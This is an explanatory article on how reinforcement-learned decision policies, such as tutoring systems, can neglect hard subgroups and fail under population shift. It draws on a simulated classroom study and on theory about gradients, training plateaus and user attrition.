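# Robustness of learned decision policies to changes in the population they serve

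## Policies, populations and kinds of population shift

A decision policy is a procedure that uses information about a user to choose the next action. Schools, clinics and online services use these policies to decide whom to tutor, when to send a reminder or which treatment to suggest. People write some policies by hand as explicit rules and train others with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that fit a policy to real or simulated experience by rewarding good outcomes. Developers usually judge a policy by its average result over users like those in training. That average can be good even when results are poor for one subgroup, and the problem becomes apparent when that subgroup makes up a larger share of users. Robustness to population change is how well a policy's results hold up when the users differ from those in training.

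The evidence on learned policies is mixed. In one simulated classroom, a learned tutor did much worse once struggling students became common, while several trials with real students found that learned tutors helped weaker students most. We need to define some terms before we can sort out this disagreement.

### A tutor as the running example

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment*, built a simulated classroom called SimEdu, in which software decides how to help a student between lectures, which we treat as a week apart. The state is everything about the student that affects what happens next. In SimEdu, it consists of the student's mastery of each concept and a motivation level that represents study skills, discipline and outside pressures. The actions include tutoring the student, giving a short quiz (a "probe")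 to measure mastery, or leaving the student alone. Tutoring closes part of the gap between the student's mastery and a target level, and closes more of it for a motivated student.

The reward is a numerical score for each week. In SimEdu it is the sum of the marks from any exam, a small amount for the student's remaining free time, and a bonus at the end for passing. In one version of the course, the exam has a weight of 0.4, the pass bonus is 0.6, and the pass mark is 75%. Before free time is added, a student who scores 74% therefore earns about 0.30, while one who scores 75% earns 0.90. Without the free-time term, the best policy would be to tutor everybody as much as possible.

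A policy chooses an action in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) describes the central idea as specifying the system's goal and leaving its behavior to training. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often discounting later rewards. One common method, the deep Q-network (DQN), trains a neural network to predict the future reward of each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction.

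A rule-based policy specifies its behaviour explicitly. The main rule in SimEdu is to tutor a student until estimated mastery exceeds 85%, which leaves a margin above the pass mark, and then stop. Anyone can tell from this rule how it will treat a student at 60%, and the threshold is the same however many weak students the class has. A DQN's behaviour, by contrast, depends on the reward and the students it was trained on, so two identical networks trained on different classes can treat the same student differently.

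### The population as a mixture

The population is the set of users a policy serves, which can be described as subgroups and the share of each. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, define a separate value for each subgroup and treat a population policy as one that maximises a weighted average of those values. In symbols:

V(π; w) = Σ_g w_g · V_g(π)

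Here π is the policy and g is a subgroup of the population. The weight w_g is g's share of the population, and w is the list of all the shares, which add up to one. The subgroup value V_g(π) is the average total reward that π achieves for users in g, and V(π; w) is the average value over the whole population.

SimEdu gives numbers for this formula. The figures below are average total rewards in its simplest course, where the tutor can fully observe mastery and motivation. They can exceed 1 because the total adds free time to the grade and the pass bonus.

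| Policy | Strong students | Weak students |
|---|---|---|
| Never tutor | 1.117 | 0.479 |
| Always tutor | 1.023 | 0.952 |
| Best score among the policies compared | 1.117 | 1.031 |

Constant tutoring raises the weak students' pass rate from 2.9% to 94.2%. Yet in a class with 10% weak students, the formula gives never tutoring a higher average value (1.053) than always tutoring (1.016). Always tutoring has the higher average once weak students make up about one sixth of the class. When they make up half, the formula gives 0.80 for never tutoring and 0.99 for always tutoring. Jiang and colleagues also ran the half-and-half class directly and measured nearly the same values, 0.79 and 0.99.

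For a fixed policy, the average value changes linearly with the subgroup shares. It is never below the worst-group value, which is the lowest of the subgroup values, and equals it only when the worst-off subgroup is the entire population. Someone who knows the subgroup values can predict the policy's average value for any mix of subgroups.

This arithmetic assumes that one user's treatment doesn't affect the others. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that this assumption often fails in healthcare, where an appointment for one patient can delay another's. Similarly, if more weak students arrive at a school with a fixed number of tutoring hours, each gets fewer hours, and the subgroup values themselves drop.

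### Hard subgroups and underserved subgroups

Weak students in SimEdu score below strong students even under constant tutoring, so that gap is not a sign of neglect. A subgroup is hard if it does worse under any policy, and a policy also underserves it if a better policy was available. The shortfall measures how much a policy underserves a subgroup, and equals the best value achievable for the subgroup minus the value the policy delivers.

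Shortfall here is the gap between a group's score and its best score in the table, which stands in for the best achievable. Never tutoring leaves weak students with a shortfall of 0.552 and strong students with none, so it clearly neglects weak students. Under constant tutoring, which group fares worse depends on the measure. Weak students still have the lower raw score, but strong students have a slightly larger shortfall (0.094 against 0.079) because they lose free time to sessions they mostly did not need.

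Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, define a prediction model's "regret" on a subgroup as its expected error there minus the smallest expected error any model in the same class could reach. They warn that a method that minimises only the worst raw error can be dominated by a subgroup whose errors no model can reduce. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives a small example with one noise-free data source and one that behaves like a coin flip. Minimising the worst raw error there leaves a worst regret of 0.21, while minimising regret directly reduces it to 0.03.

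Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reach a related conclusion about medical prediction. Even a model that predicts as well as possible for every subgroup will generally score differently across them, because the subgroups differ in health and circumstances. Equal scores are therefore an unreliable sign of fair treatment. In some cases, comparing like with like, such as patients with the same recorded characteristics, removes the whole gap.

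The shortfall is hard to use in practice because nobody observes the best achievable value outside a simulation. That value also depends on which actions are available. In SimEdu, the best score for weak students was 0.954 with tutoring alone and 1.031 after a study-skills session was added, so part of the apparent difficulty of helping these students came from the limited set of available actions.

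Bi and colleagues note that a group at high risk of a bad outcome does not necessarily respond differently to treatment. In the harder subgroups that matter most here, members rarely reach a good outcome unless they receive more help than others, but the extra help does improve their chances.

### What the tutor cannot observe

Real tutors cannot directly observe mastery or motivation. Under this condition, called partial observability, the policy lacks access to part of the state and has to work from an estimate. The textbook approach in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the unknown state with a belief state, which gives the probability of each state the user could be in, given every observation and action so far. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each new observation. In principle, a policy that uses the belief state can do as well as one that uses the full history, but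 computing the beliefs and the best policy exactly is infeasible for most problems.

SimEdu approximates mastery by sorting it into four levels and tracking the probability of each, using patterns from earlier students. The population therefore affects both the learned policy and the estimates on which any policy acts. If the earlier students were mostly strong, the estimate for a weak newcomer may start too high, and a rule such as "tutor until 85%" will rely on that inaccurate estimate.

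Subgroup membership is often hidden. The formal model for this is the latent Markov decision process, which *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes as a collection of decision problems with the same states and actions, each with its own mixing weight. One problem is drawn at random at the start, and its identity is hidden from the policy. The mixing weights represent the population shares. In the worst case, the best policy must use the user's entire history, which makes it very hard to find and impractically large to store. Simpler policies treat two students with the same recorded state identically, even when one needs far more help because of an unrecorded difference.

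### What can change

Researchers first classified these changes for predictors, which are models that label cases without acting on them. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) modelled the training and deployment data as mixtures of the same subgroups in different proportions, and distinguished four basic types of subpopulation shift. For a model that predicts which students will fail, spurious correlation could mean that nearly all evening students in the training data failed for reasons unrelated to the hour, making "evening" a misleading clue. Attribute imbalance could mean that the data contain few evening students, and class imbalance that they contain few failures. In attribute generalisation, the data might contain no evening students at all. *ProME* (2026) still describes subpopulation shift as a change in subgroup proportions that can occur while the distribution within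 each subgroup stays fixed.

A predictor takes no actions, so this scheme has no place for a change in how users respond to them. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, fill the gap by splitting one step of interaction into five components:

- the distribution of starting states, p(s₀);
- the observation mechanism, p(o | s), which turns a state s into an observation o;
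- the policy implementation, which turns the policy into an executed action a;
- the transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), which produce the next state s′;
- the reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′), which produces the reward r.

On their account, a shift requires a change in at least one of these mechanisms. A policy that is still learning will produce different data even in an unchanged world, so a change in the data alone does not count as a shift.

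Four kinds of population shift matter for a tutor. The simplest is a change in subgroup shares, as when a school opens its course to everyone and weak students go from a tenth of the class to half. Each kind of student learns as before, so only w changes in the mixture formula. In the 2026 taxonomy, this is a shift in starting states if the state includes the student's type.

The shift is more severe when new kinds of user arrive. A tutor trained on teenagers may have to teach adults who last studied mathematics twenty years ago. Their share rises from zero, and training gives no evidence about their subgroup value, so the formula cannot predict the new average.

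Users may also respond differently to the same action. Suppose many students take evening jobs, and an hour of tutoring now raises their mastery only half as much as before. The class list is unchanged, but the transition dynamics have shifted, and so have the subgroup values.

Finally, the measurement can change. If the school adopts an easier quiz, a reading of 85% may correspond to true mastery of 70%. The hand-written rule then ends tutoring for a student who is still below the pass mark, so being hand-written does not protect a rule against this kind of shift.

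The remaining two components concern the system more than its users. A school that raises the pass mark changes the reward, and an engineer who rounds a network's numbers to run it on cheaper hardware may change the implementation.

These categories are harder to tell apart when part of the state is hidden. Suppose a tutoring session adds 10 points of mastery for motivated students and 4 for unmotivated ones, and the records show mastery but not motivation. If 80% of students are motivated, the average gain is 8.8 points; if 50% are, it is 7. Each kind of student still gains as much as before, but anyone looking at the records would conclude that tutoring had become less effective. Shifts can also mask each other. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts on the left 70% of the time before the shift and 30% after it. The shift also mirrors the robot's camera, so it still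 registers "left" in 70% of starts. Similarly, if a weaker intake sits an easier placement test, the change could go unnoticed until the tutor acts and the students fail to progress as expected.

Any of the five components can change between training and deployment, as when a school buys a tutor developed elsewhere, or during use, as when motivation collapses in mid-semester. Researchers call the first case out-of-distribution generalisation and the second non-stationarity. A claim that a policy is "robust to shift" therefore means little unless it specifies which component changed, when and by how much. For example, in one set of simulated robot-hand tasks that Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate under severe colour changes and about 81% under severe changes of camera view.

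### Why shift is harder for policies than for predictors

In healthcare, Zhao distinguishes a predictor, which has to stay accurate on a new population, from a policy, which also has to work in the states that its own actions bring about. The same distinction applies to tutoring. Wrongly predicting that one student will pass doesn't change the next case, but a tutoring policy that wrongly withholds help has to teach the same student a week later, when the student is further behind.

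Small errors can add up over a conversation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) bounds this effect in multi-turn dialogue by comparing a learned policy with the one that produced its training data. If the two differ by at most ε at each turn, the mismatch between the situations they encounter by turn t can reach t times ε. Summed over a whole conversation, the upper limit on the loss grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, so doubling the length about quadruples it. Many policies will do better than this limit. The paper gives the example of a mathematics tutor that makes a minor logical slip in its first turn and then has to continue from a flawed explanation, a situation absent from its training. The policy causes this kind of shift by itself, before any change in the population.

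A policy's actions also affect how much information it gets about each student. In SimEdu, a tutoring session reveals a good deal about a student's mastery, while a lecture reveals nothing. If a policy wrongly treats a weak student as strong and withholds tutoring, it therefore misses the evidence that would correct the error, at least until the next probe or exam.

Standard training may not teach a policy to recover from a mistake. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained a DQN to name the item of clothing in a picture, guessing repeatedly until it was right. On unfamiliar pictures, the DQN either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong answer every time. A variant that ruled out failed guesses did better on new pictures, though both did equally well on the training set. The DQN failed this way because a network that can name every training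 picture gains no reward from learning a sensible second guess. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as implicit partial observability, because limited experience leaves a new case uncertain even when the picture contains all the information needed. The new pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures, so the failure did not require a population shift, but a shift makes unfamiliar cases more common.

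Repeated contact with a user can also make a policy more robust. The 85% rule keeps tutoring a slow learner while the estimate stays low, so a weak student receives more help than a strong one, whatever the proportion of each in the class. A learned policy could acquire the same behaviour if its training favoured it strongly enough.

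## Theory: how training for the average can leave a hard subgroup behind

Training can produce a policy that neglects a hard subgroup for two different reasons. Sometimes neglecting the subgroup gives the highest average value, so even a perfect learner would do it. At other times a policy that helps the subgroup would have a higher average value, but training fails to find it. More data and longer training may fix the second problem but not the first, because neglecting the subgroup would still give the highest average value.

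### Three invented policies

The figures in this example are invented. A tutoring service has easy users, who usually pass without help, and hard users, who usually fail without it. The policy "wait" tutors no one, "help everyone" tutors everyone, and "test first" gives everyone a short test and tutors those who do badly. As in SimEdu, the reward combines results with free time, so unneeded tutoring lowers it.

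| Policy | Easy users | Hard users | Average with 5% hard | Average with 75% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.0800 | 0.8000 |
| Help everyone | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.0285 | 1.0075 |
| Test first | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.0755 | 1.0125 |

Let h be the share of hard users. The average value of "wait" is 1.10 − 0.40h, and that of "help everyone" is 1.03 − 0.03h. They are equal when 0.37h = 0.07, so "help everyone" overtakes "wait" once about 19% of users are hard. Below that share, the easy users' total loss from unneeded tutoring, at 0.07 each, is larger than the hard users' total gain, at 0.30 each. "Test first" overtakes "wait" at about 6.5% and remains the best of the three until hard users make up about 83% of the population.

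With 5% hard users, "wait" gives the highest average reward. Switching to "test first" would raise each hard user's reward by 0.29, which adds 0.0145 to the average, but it would lower each easy user's reward by 0.02, which subtracts 0.019. A developer who wanted the highest average and knew every number in the table exactly would still choose "wait", so hard users would have a shortfall of 0.30 even without any learning error.

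The training average is also a poor predictor of performance after a population shift. With 5% hard users, "wait" averages 0.0045 more than "test first", a gap most developers would ignore. With 75% hard users, "wait" averages 0.2125 less, a gap about 47 times as large.

### Why maximising the average should help everyone

A defender of training for the average could fairly object that the table omits the best policy, which is to help the hard users and leave the easy ones alone. That policy would earn 1.10 on easy users and 1.00 on hard ones, for an average of 1.095 with 5% hard users and 1.025 with 75%. Both averages are higher than any in the table for the same population. There would be no trade-off between the subgroups, and no reason to change the policy when the mix changed.

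The objection holds well beyond this example. If a policy can recognise the subgroups and act separately for each, it maximises the average value by maximising the value for every subgroup. Making up a small share of the population reduces a subgroup's weight in the average, but it doesn't change which action is best for that subgroup. Even if only one user in a thousand belonged to the hard subgroup, neglecting that user would slightly lower the average reward without benefiting anyone else.

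The same conclusion follows from a standard formula for deciding who should receive a treatment. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, writes x for a person's recorded characteristics and τ(x) for the average gain from treating people with those characteristics. The policy sets π(x) to 1 to treat a person and to 0 to withhold treatment. Its advantage is

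A(π) = E[(2π(x) − 1) · τ(x)]

where E is the average over the population. The factor 2π(x) − 1 equals +1 for people the policy treats and −1 for everyone else. An unrestricted policy therefore maximises A by treating exactly those people for whom τ(x) is positive, and the mix of people has no place in that rule.

Mandal nevertheless warns that a policy optimal for the training population can perform arbitrarily badly on another. This warning is compatible with the formula. It applies when the policy must come from a limited class, such as simple scoring rules, and has to serve some people worse to serve others better. It also applies when the training population contains nobody like the new arrivals.

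So the argument for expecting good treatment of hard users depends on several premises:

- The policy can recognise them at no cost.
- It can change how it treats them without changing how it treats everyone else.
- Helping them raises the reward, after all costs.
- The training data include enough of them, and enough cases in which they received help.
- Training finds the best available policy, and developers deploy it.

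In the three-policy example, free recognition is the only condition that fails. Finding out which users are hard leaves each easy user 0.02 worse off and each hard user 0.01 worse off, and even this small effect makes the subgroup's share matter again.

The reward can also lead a policy to neglect a student who is easy to recognise. Suppose tutoring would raise a SimEdu student's exam score from 40% to 60%, still too low to earn the pass bonus. With the exam weight of 0.4, the improvement adds only 0.08 to the reward. If the sessions use up free time worth 0.10, the policy with the highest average reward does not tutor this student.

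Treating a small subgroup separately is also statistically risky because, as Bi and colleagues note, fully separate estimates are unstable when data are scarce. A common remedy, partial pooling, moves each group's estimate towards the population's, and moves it further when the group has few data. In the invented example, tutoring changes a hard user's reward by +0.30, but with 5% hard users it changes the population average by −0.0515. If the pooled estimate gives the hard users' own data less than about 15% of the weight, the estimated benefit turns negative and the policy stops tutoring hard users, even though it identifies them perfectly.

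### When the policy cannot tell who is hard

The service usually can't be certain whether a user is hard. Suppose it must choose between waiting and tutoring for a user who is hard with probability p. Tutoring brings an expected gain of 0.30p − 0.07(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 19%. The break-even probability for a single user is therefore the same as the break-even share of hard users in the population.

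Now suppose that 60% of hard users and 20% of easy users miss the first homework. In a training population of 1,000 with 5% hard users, 30 hard users and 190 easy ones miss it. A user who misses it has a 14% chance of being hard, so waiting is still the better choice. In the population with 75% hard users, a user who misses the homework has a 90% chance of being hard, and even one who hands it in has a 60% chance. The best action for the same record therefore differs between the two populations, even though hard and easy users behave the same way in both.

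A policy that calculates p explicitly could adapt if someone supplied the new shares. A neural network that goes straight from records to actions has no such number to correct, because training has mixed the old shares into its weights. If developers deploy it unchanged, it will keep waiting in a population where it should tutor everyone.

Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, study this problem for policies learned from past records. They assume people can differ both in how their states change after an action and in the rewards they receive. When people do differ, methods that assume the same process for everyone give biased estimates of each person's future reward, which leads to a suboptimal policy. The authors warn that the harm may be greatest for under-represented or disadvantaged people.

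The paper's method estimates a hidden variable for each person from that person's history, and favors similar estimates for people with similar histories. Under certain conditions, its error provably shrinks at the same rate as if the subgroups were known from the start. A long enough history can therefore make up for a missing subgroup label. But the records must cover the actions that a good policy would take, at least for other members of the same subgroup. If nobody like the new student ever received tutoring, the method cannot determine that tutoring would help.

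### Little weight in each update

The remaining failures arise from the way training works, so they can occur even when the policy can recognise hard users. Policy-gradient methods repeatedly estimate the gradient, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that would raise expected reward fastest, and take a small step in that direction.

The gradient of the average value, like the average itself, weights each subgroup by its share of users. If both subgroups have gradients of the same size, the hard 5% of users supply 5% of the total. Each training step also uses only a small batch of users, and a random batch of 20 contains no hard user 36% of the time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same observation about predictors, that minority groups contribute less to the training objective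 and so tend to suffer larger errors.

A small contribution slows learning but doesn't have to prevent it. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied networks that learn several tasks whose gradients conflict. They argue that conflict alone is harmless, because the average of the gradients is still the right direction for the average objective. Conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the objective curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than expected from the gradient and harms the other task more. When they removed the conflicting part of each gradient, performance on a set of reinforcement learning tasks rose by more than 30 percentage points. Those were separate tasks, but two kinds of user who need different actions from the same network could conflict in the same way.

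Giving subgroups equal shares of the training data wouldn't guarantee them equal influence either. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models on several tasks, sampled equally often. In one set of mathematics tasks, the gradients for simple arithmetic were up to 5.7 times as large as those for the others (33 times when squared), yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Across tasks, they found no consistent link between gradient size and difficulty. A hard subgroup may therefore have much more or much less influence than its share suggests, so a developer has to measure that influence directly.

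### Cases that always fail

A policy-gradient method compares the rewards from different attempts at a case and makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the method has no basis for favoring any action.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For a given input, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. The bound is close to zero when rewards barely vary, even if all of them are poor. They extended the result to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and the failing input contributes a negligible part of that gradient. In their experiments, language models improved slowly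 on such inputs, as expected.

In the invented example, suppose the policy can recognise hard users and helps each one with probability q. The gradient for its tendency to help them is then 0.30 × q(1 − q). This is 0.075 when the policy helps half of them, but about 0.003, or 25 times smaller, when it helps 1%. At 1%, nearly every hard user gets the same 0.70, so training provides very little evidence that help would give 1.00.

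When a policy is trained on labelled examples of the right action, the corresponding factor is 1 − q, which is largest when the policy is most wrong. Reinforcement learning has an extra factor of q because the policy learns about help only when it gives help.

This failure violates the premise that the data contain enough cases of hard users receiving help. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a DQN, which can learn from a failure that the action it tried has low value. But if every action it has tried on hard users has failed, it also has no successes to learn from.

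### Easy cases that win early

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed how these problems can combine. They analysed a decision problem with two contexts and two actions. In each context, the correct action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The policy has a separate parameter for each context and one that both contexts share. Since the contexts call for opposite actions, any change to the shared parameter that helps one context hurts the other.

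Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates in the two contexts. With equally common contexts and very small steps, the first success rate changes in proportion to

J₁(1 − J₁) · [2J₁(1 − J₁) − J₂(1 − J₂)]

If the policy's success rate starts at 10% in the first (hard) context and 50% in the second (easy) one, the bracket is 0.18 − 0.25. This is negative, so training initially makes the policy worse in the hard context. This happens even though the contexts are equally common and the policy could succeed in both.

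The effect is much stronger when the hard context is rare. If the hard context makes up 5% of training, the bracket becomes 0.05 × 2J₁(1 − J₁) − 0.95 × J₂(1 − J₂). If the policy initially succeeds in the hard context 10% of the time, that rate keeps falling until the policy succeeds in the easy context more than 99% of the time.

In this model the policy eventually learns the hard context, but only after a plateau during which the average hardly improves. When Schaul and colleagues extended the problem to eight contexts, each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. A developer who stops training once the average levels off could easily stop on a plateau, before the policy has learned the hard context. In that case, the premise that training finds the best available policy fails.

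The plateaus occur when shared parameters interfere with each other and the policy's own behaviour generates its training data. They disappeared when the researchers either used a separate network for each context or collected data with uniformly random actions. The researchers add that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning, possibly because common engineering practices prevent them. Shared parameters can also help. *POPE* (2026) found that training on a closely related easy problem slightly sped up progress on a hard one, while an unrelated easy problem stalled it.

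The analysis applies most directly to methods that learn only from their current policy's behaviour. A DQN also learns from older experience, which should weaken the effect. But it trains its predictions partly on its other predictions, and Schaul and colleagues suggest this could favour situations it already predicts well.

Deployment can narrow the data further. Suppose 5% of users are hard and a policy has come to help them only 1% of the time. For every 2,000 users it serves, it will help one hard user and wait with the other 99. Anyone who retrains the policy on those records will have almost no evidence about helping hard users.

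*Scaling the Queue* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to sort complaints to New York City, raises the concern that retraining a policy on its own decisions could gradually reduce coverage further in areas where it escalates few complaints. The paper does not measure this effect. One safeguard it proposes is to escalate a random sample of low-priority complaints, so that the records still include what happens when the city responds to them.

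### Choosing a checkpoint by its average

During training, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and often deploy the one with the best average score. The effect of this choice on hard subgroups is easier to show with arithmetic than with published experiments.

Suppose two checkpoints behave like "wait" and "test first", and a developer tries each on 1,000 users, 5% of them hard. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.013, three times the true gap of 0.0045. "Wait" will come out ahead about 63% of the time, so the choice is not much better than a coin toss. After a shift to 75% hard users, the same choice changes average reward by 0.21.

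The same test shows a much clearer difference among hard users. Each checkpoint serves 50 of them, and on them "test first" leads by 0.29, almost five times the standard error. A developer who knew which users were hard, as one would in a simulator, could see this difference without collecting more data. The checkpoint step fails when developers deploy the policy with the best overall score and don't check the subgroup scores.

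Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They trained language models on mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose throughout, but after about 300 steps the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the original model's. They argue that this happened because problems the model could already solve crowded out the others. Selecting by average accuracy would have favoured the later checkpoints, which could solve fewer problems.

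### Users who leave

So far the training population has stayed fixed. In practice, people who get poor service may leave, and developers then retrain the policy on those who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues gave an early formal account of this loop. In their model, the expected number of users in a subgroup changes from one round to the next as follows:

next users = current users × fraction who stay + newcomers

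The fraction who stay falls as the subgroup's errors rise.

In the invented example, suppose 950 easy and 50 hard newcomers arrive each term. Under "wait", 80% of easy users but only 40% of hard users stay from one term to the next. By the formula, the numbers settle at 4,750 easy users and about 83 hard users, so the hard share drops from 5% to 1.7%. The average value of "wait" rises from 1.080 to 1.093 because many of the users it serves badly have left, and its lead over "test first" more than triples. A developer looking only at these averages could wrongly conclude that the service had improved and that there was more reason to keep using "wait".

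A model that starts out fair can still leave one group behind. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that began with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had almost disappeared from the data. They proved that a fair balance is unstable if reducing one group's error raises the other's by enough, where the threshold depends on how strongly users react to errors.

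Their evidence from real people is more limited. They asked 1,000 crowdworkers to try text-autocomplete systems and say whether they would keep using them. They then simulated the long-run effects from the answers, without observing whether users left over time. The work also concerns predictors, so applying it to tutors or other decision policies is an extrapolation.

Later simulations show how sensitive the outcome is to assumptions about who leaves and who joins. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example with two groups, initially 70% and 30% of the population, in which the group with the larger error loses share each round. The first update cuts the smaller group to 26%, and repeated retraining eventually eliminates it. They also warn that some standard methods for protecting disadvantaged groups can prevent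 such a system from stabilizing.

Recruitment can have a similar effect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender in which newcomers tended to resemble existing users, and one group's share of users fell from about half to 8.9%. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reports the same kind of drift from a small initial difference, where one group had a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation and the other had a 40% chance.

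When several services compete, someone who leaves one may find a better one. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, modelled services that retrain on their own users while users move towards whichever service works best for them. In the outcomes that are stable under small disturbances, each subgroup settles with a single service. They also found that having more services lowers overall error. A subgroup that one tutoring company serves badly could therefore do well with another that specialises in it.

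However, specialisation can leave a service unable to serve the wider population well. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) judged services by their error on the whole population, including people who currently use a competitor. In their model, some users choose by quality and others by habit or loyalty. They proved that when habit decides at least half of the choices, a service in some markets becomes arbitrarily bad for the full population, even though one model could serve everyone well. In the case they constructed, the service makes no errors on the users who habitually prefer it.

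Dean and colleagues asked how well people fare with the services they have chosen, while Narang and colleagues asked how each service would perform on everybody. The second question matters more for robustness to a population shift, because if a competitor closed and its users moved across, a specialised service would have to serve people who rarely appeared in its training data. Narang and colleagues propose that services learn about such people by querying their competitors' models, which works if those models are good enough.

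The loop depends on badly served people leaving, and they don't always do so. Students in a compulsory course, for example, usually cannot leave even if the tutoring software is poor. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) followed drivers on an online platform and found no evidence that new minority drivers left more often than other new drivers. Minority drivers as a whole were more likely to stay. That platform did not involve a learned policy, but the result shows that developers need to measure whether people leave instead of assuming they do.

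## A simulated classroom in which the learned policy failed harder classes

In the SimEdu experiments by Jiang and colleagues, training appears to have left a hard subgroup behind. With a DQN trained on a typical class, 96.4% of typical students passed, but only 58.2% passed in a class where three quarters of the students were weak. With a hand-written rule, 98.6% of the harder class passed.

SimEdu builds on an earlier simulation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Learning Systems*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a DQN to choose learning materials for simulated learners who had to master two skills. On 200 new learners, the DQN needed fewer steps than a rule that picked material for whichever skill was unfinished, and it still needed fewer when the researchers added errors to the estimates of ability. But every learner started from zero and learned in the same way, so there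 was no harder subgroup to neglect. The reward also subtracted a point for every step until the learner had mastered both skills, so the DQN could never increase its reward by giving up on a learner. In SimEdu, students differ and the course ends whether or not they have learned the material.

### Students, actions and hidden information

Jiang and colleagues designed the course so that strong students, whom they call "A students", pass more than 90% of the time with no help, while weak students, or "D students", almost never pass without heavy tutoring. A typical class is mostly B students, with smaller numbers of stronger and weaker students.

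Students differ in initial knowledge and in motivation, which may stay level, rise after a slow start or fall as the student burns out. Besides tutoring and probing, the tutor can hold a single study-skills session, which raises motivation for the rest of the course, or give a "nudge", which raises it briefly. Every action takes some of the student's time.

A tutoring session changes mastery C by

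ΔC = k · (C_target − C)

where k rises with motivation. The early sessions therefore add the most, because the gap is still wide.

The population-shift tests used the hardest setting, in which the tutor sees neither mastery nor motivation. The tutor gets its evidence from right and wrong answers. A student with 60% mastery has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and would get at least four right on a five-question quiz about a third of the time, so one good quiz is weak evidence that a student is safe.

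A separate component, the population model, estimates mastery by combining this evidence with a running tally of how earlier students moved between mastery levels after each action. Students report their own type in a diagnostic quiz at the start of the course. The population model uses the answer to choose which tally to apply, but the DQN does not receive it, so the mastery estimate is the DQN's only source of information about a student's type.

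### How the two tutors choose

Let Q(s, a) be a DQN's prediction for action a in state s. As Li and colleagues explain, training moves this prediction towards a target:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The target therefore contains another prediction by the same network.

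This matters in SimEdu because the rewards arrive at different times. In the shift tests, a week without interruptions earned 0.02 immediately, while the pass bonus of 0.6 came only at the end of the course. The network can connect an early tutoring session with that bonus only through a chain of later predictions, any of which may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues observed that their DQNs tended to delay tutoring and collect the free-time reward first.

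The rule, by contrast, tutors straight away, up to its 85% limit. It also offers a study-skills session or a nudge when estimated motivation is below its maximum, and probes when the mastery estimate is too uncertain. It does not account for the weight of free time in the reward.

### Results when the class changed

The researchers tested each tutor on a typical class, a class with equal numbers of A and D students, and a class with 25% A and 75% D students. The table gives pass rates, with average reward in brackets. The population model came from typical students in the first two rows and from the half-and-half class in the last row.

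| Tutor | Typical class | Half A, half D | 25% A, 75% D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 99.6% (1.0585) | 99.6% (1.0113) | 98.6% (0.9995) |
| DQN trained on the typical class | 96.4% (1.0644) | 71.4% (0.8988) | 58.2% (0.8039) |
| DQN trained on the half-and-half class | 99.9% (1.0278) | 99.5% (1.0196) | 99.0% (1.0101) |

On typical students, the typical-trained DQN earned only slightly more reward than the rule. In the hardest class it earned 0.196 less than the rule, a gap about 33 times its lead on typical students. The invented three-policy example had the same pattern.

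The bottom row is evidence against any general claim that rules are more robust than learned policies. A DQN trained on the half-and-half class passed at least 99% of students in all three classes, and in the hardest class it earned slightly more than the rule did in any run. It did worse on typical students, earning 0.037 less than the DQN trained on them. That difference equals the value of nearly two uninterrupted weeks per student. Since it also passed more of these students, the extra free time it used up must have been worth even more.

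The direction of the shift therefore mattered. A DQN trained on many weak students gave strong students more help than they needed, which took up some of their free time. A DQN trained on few weak students gave weak students too little help, and many of them failed the course.

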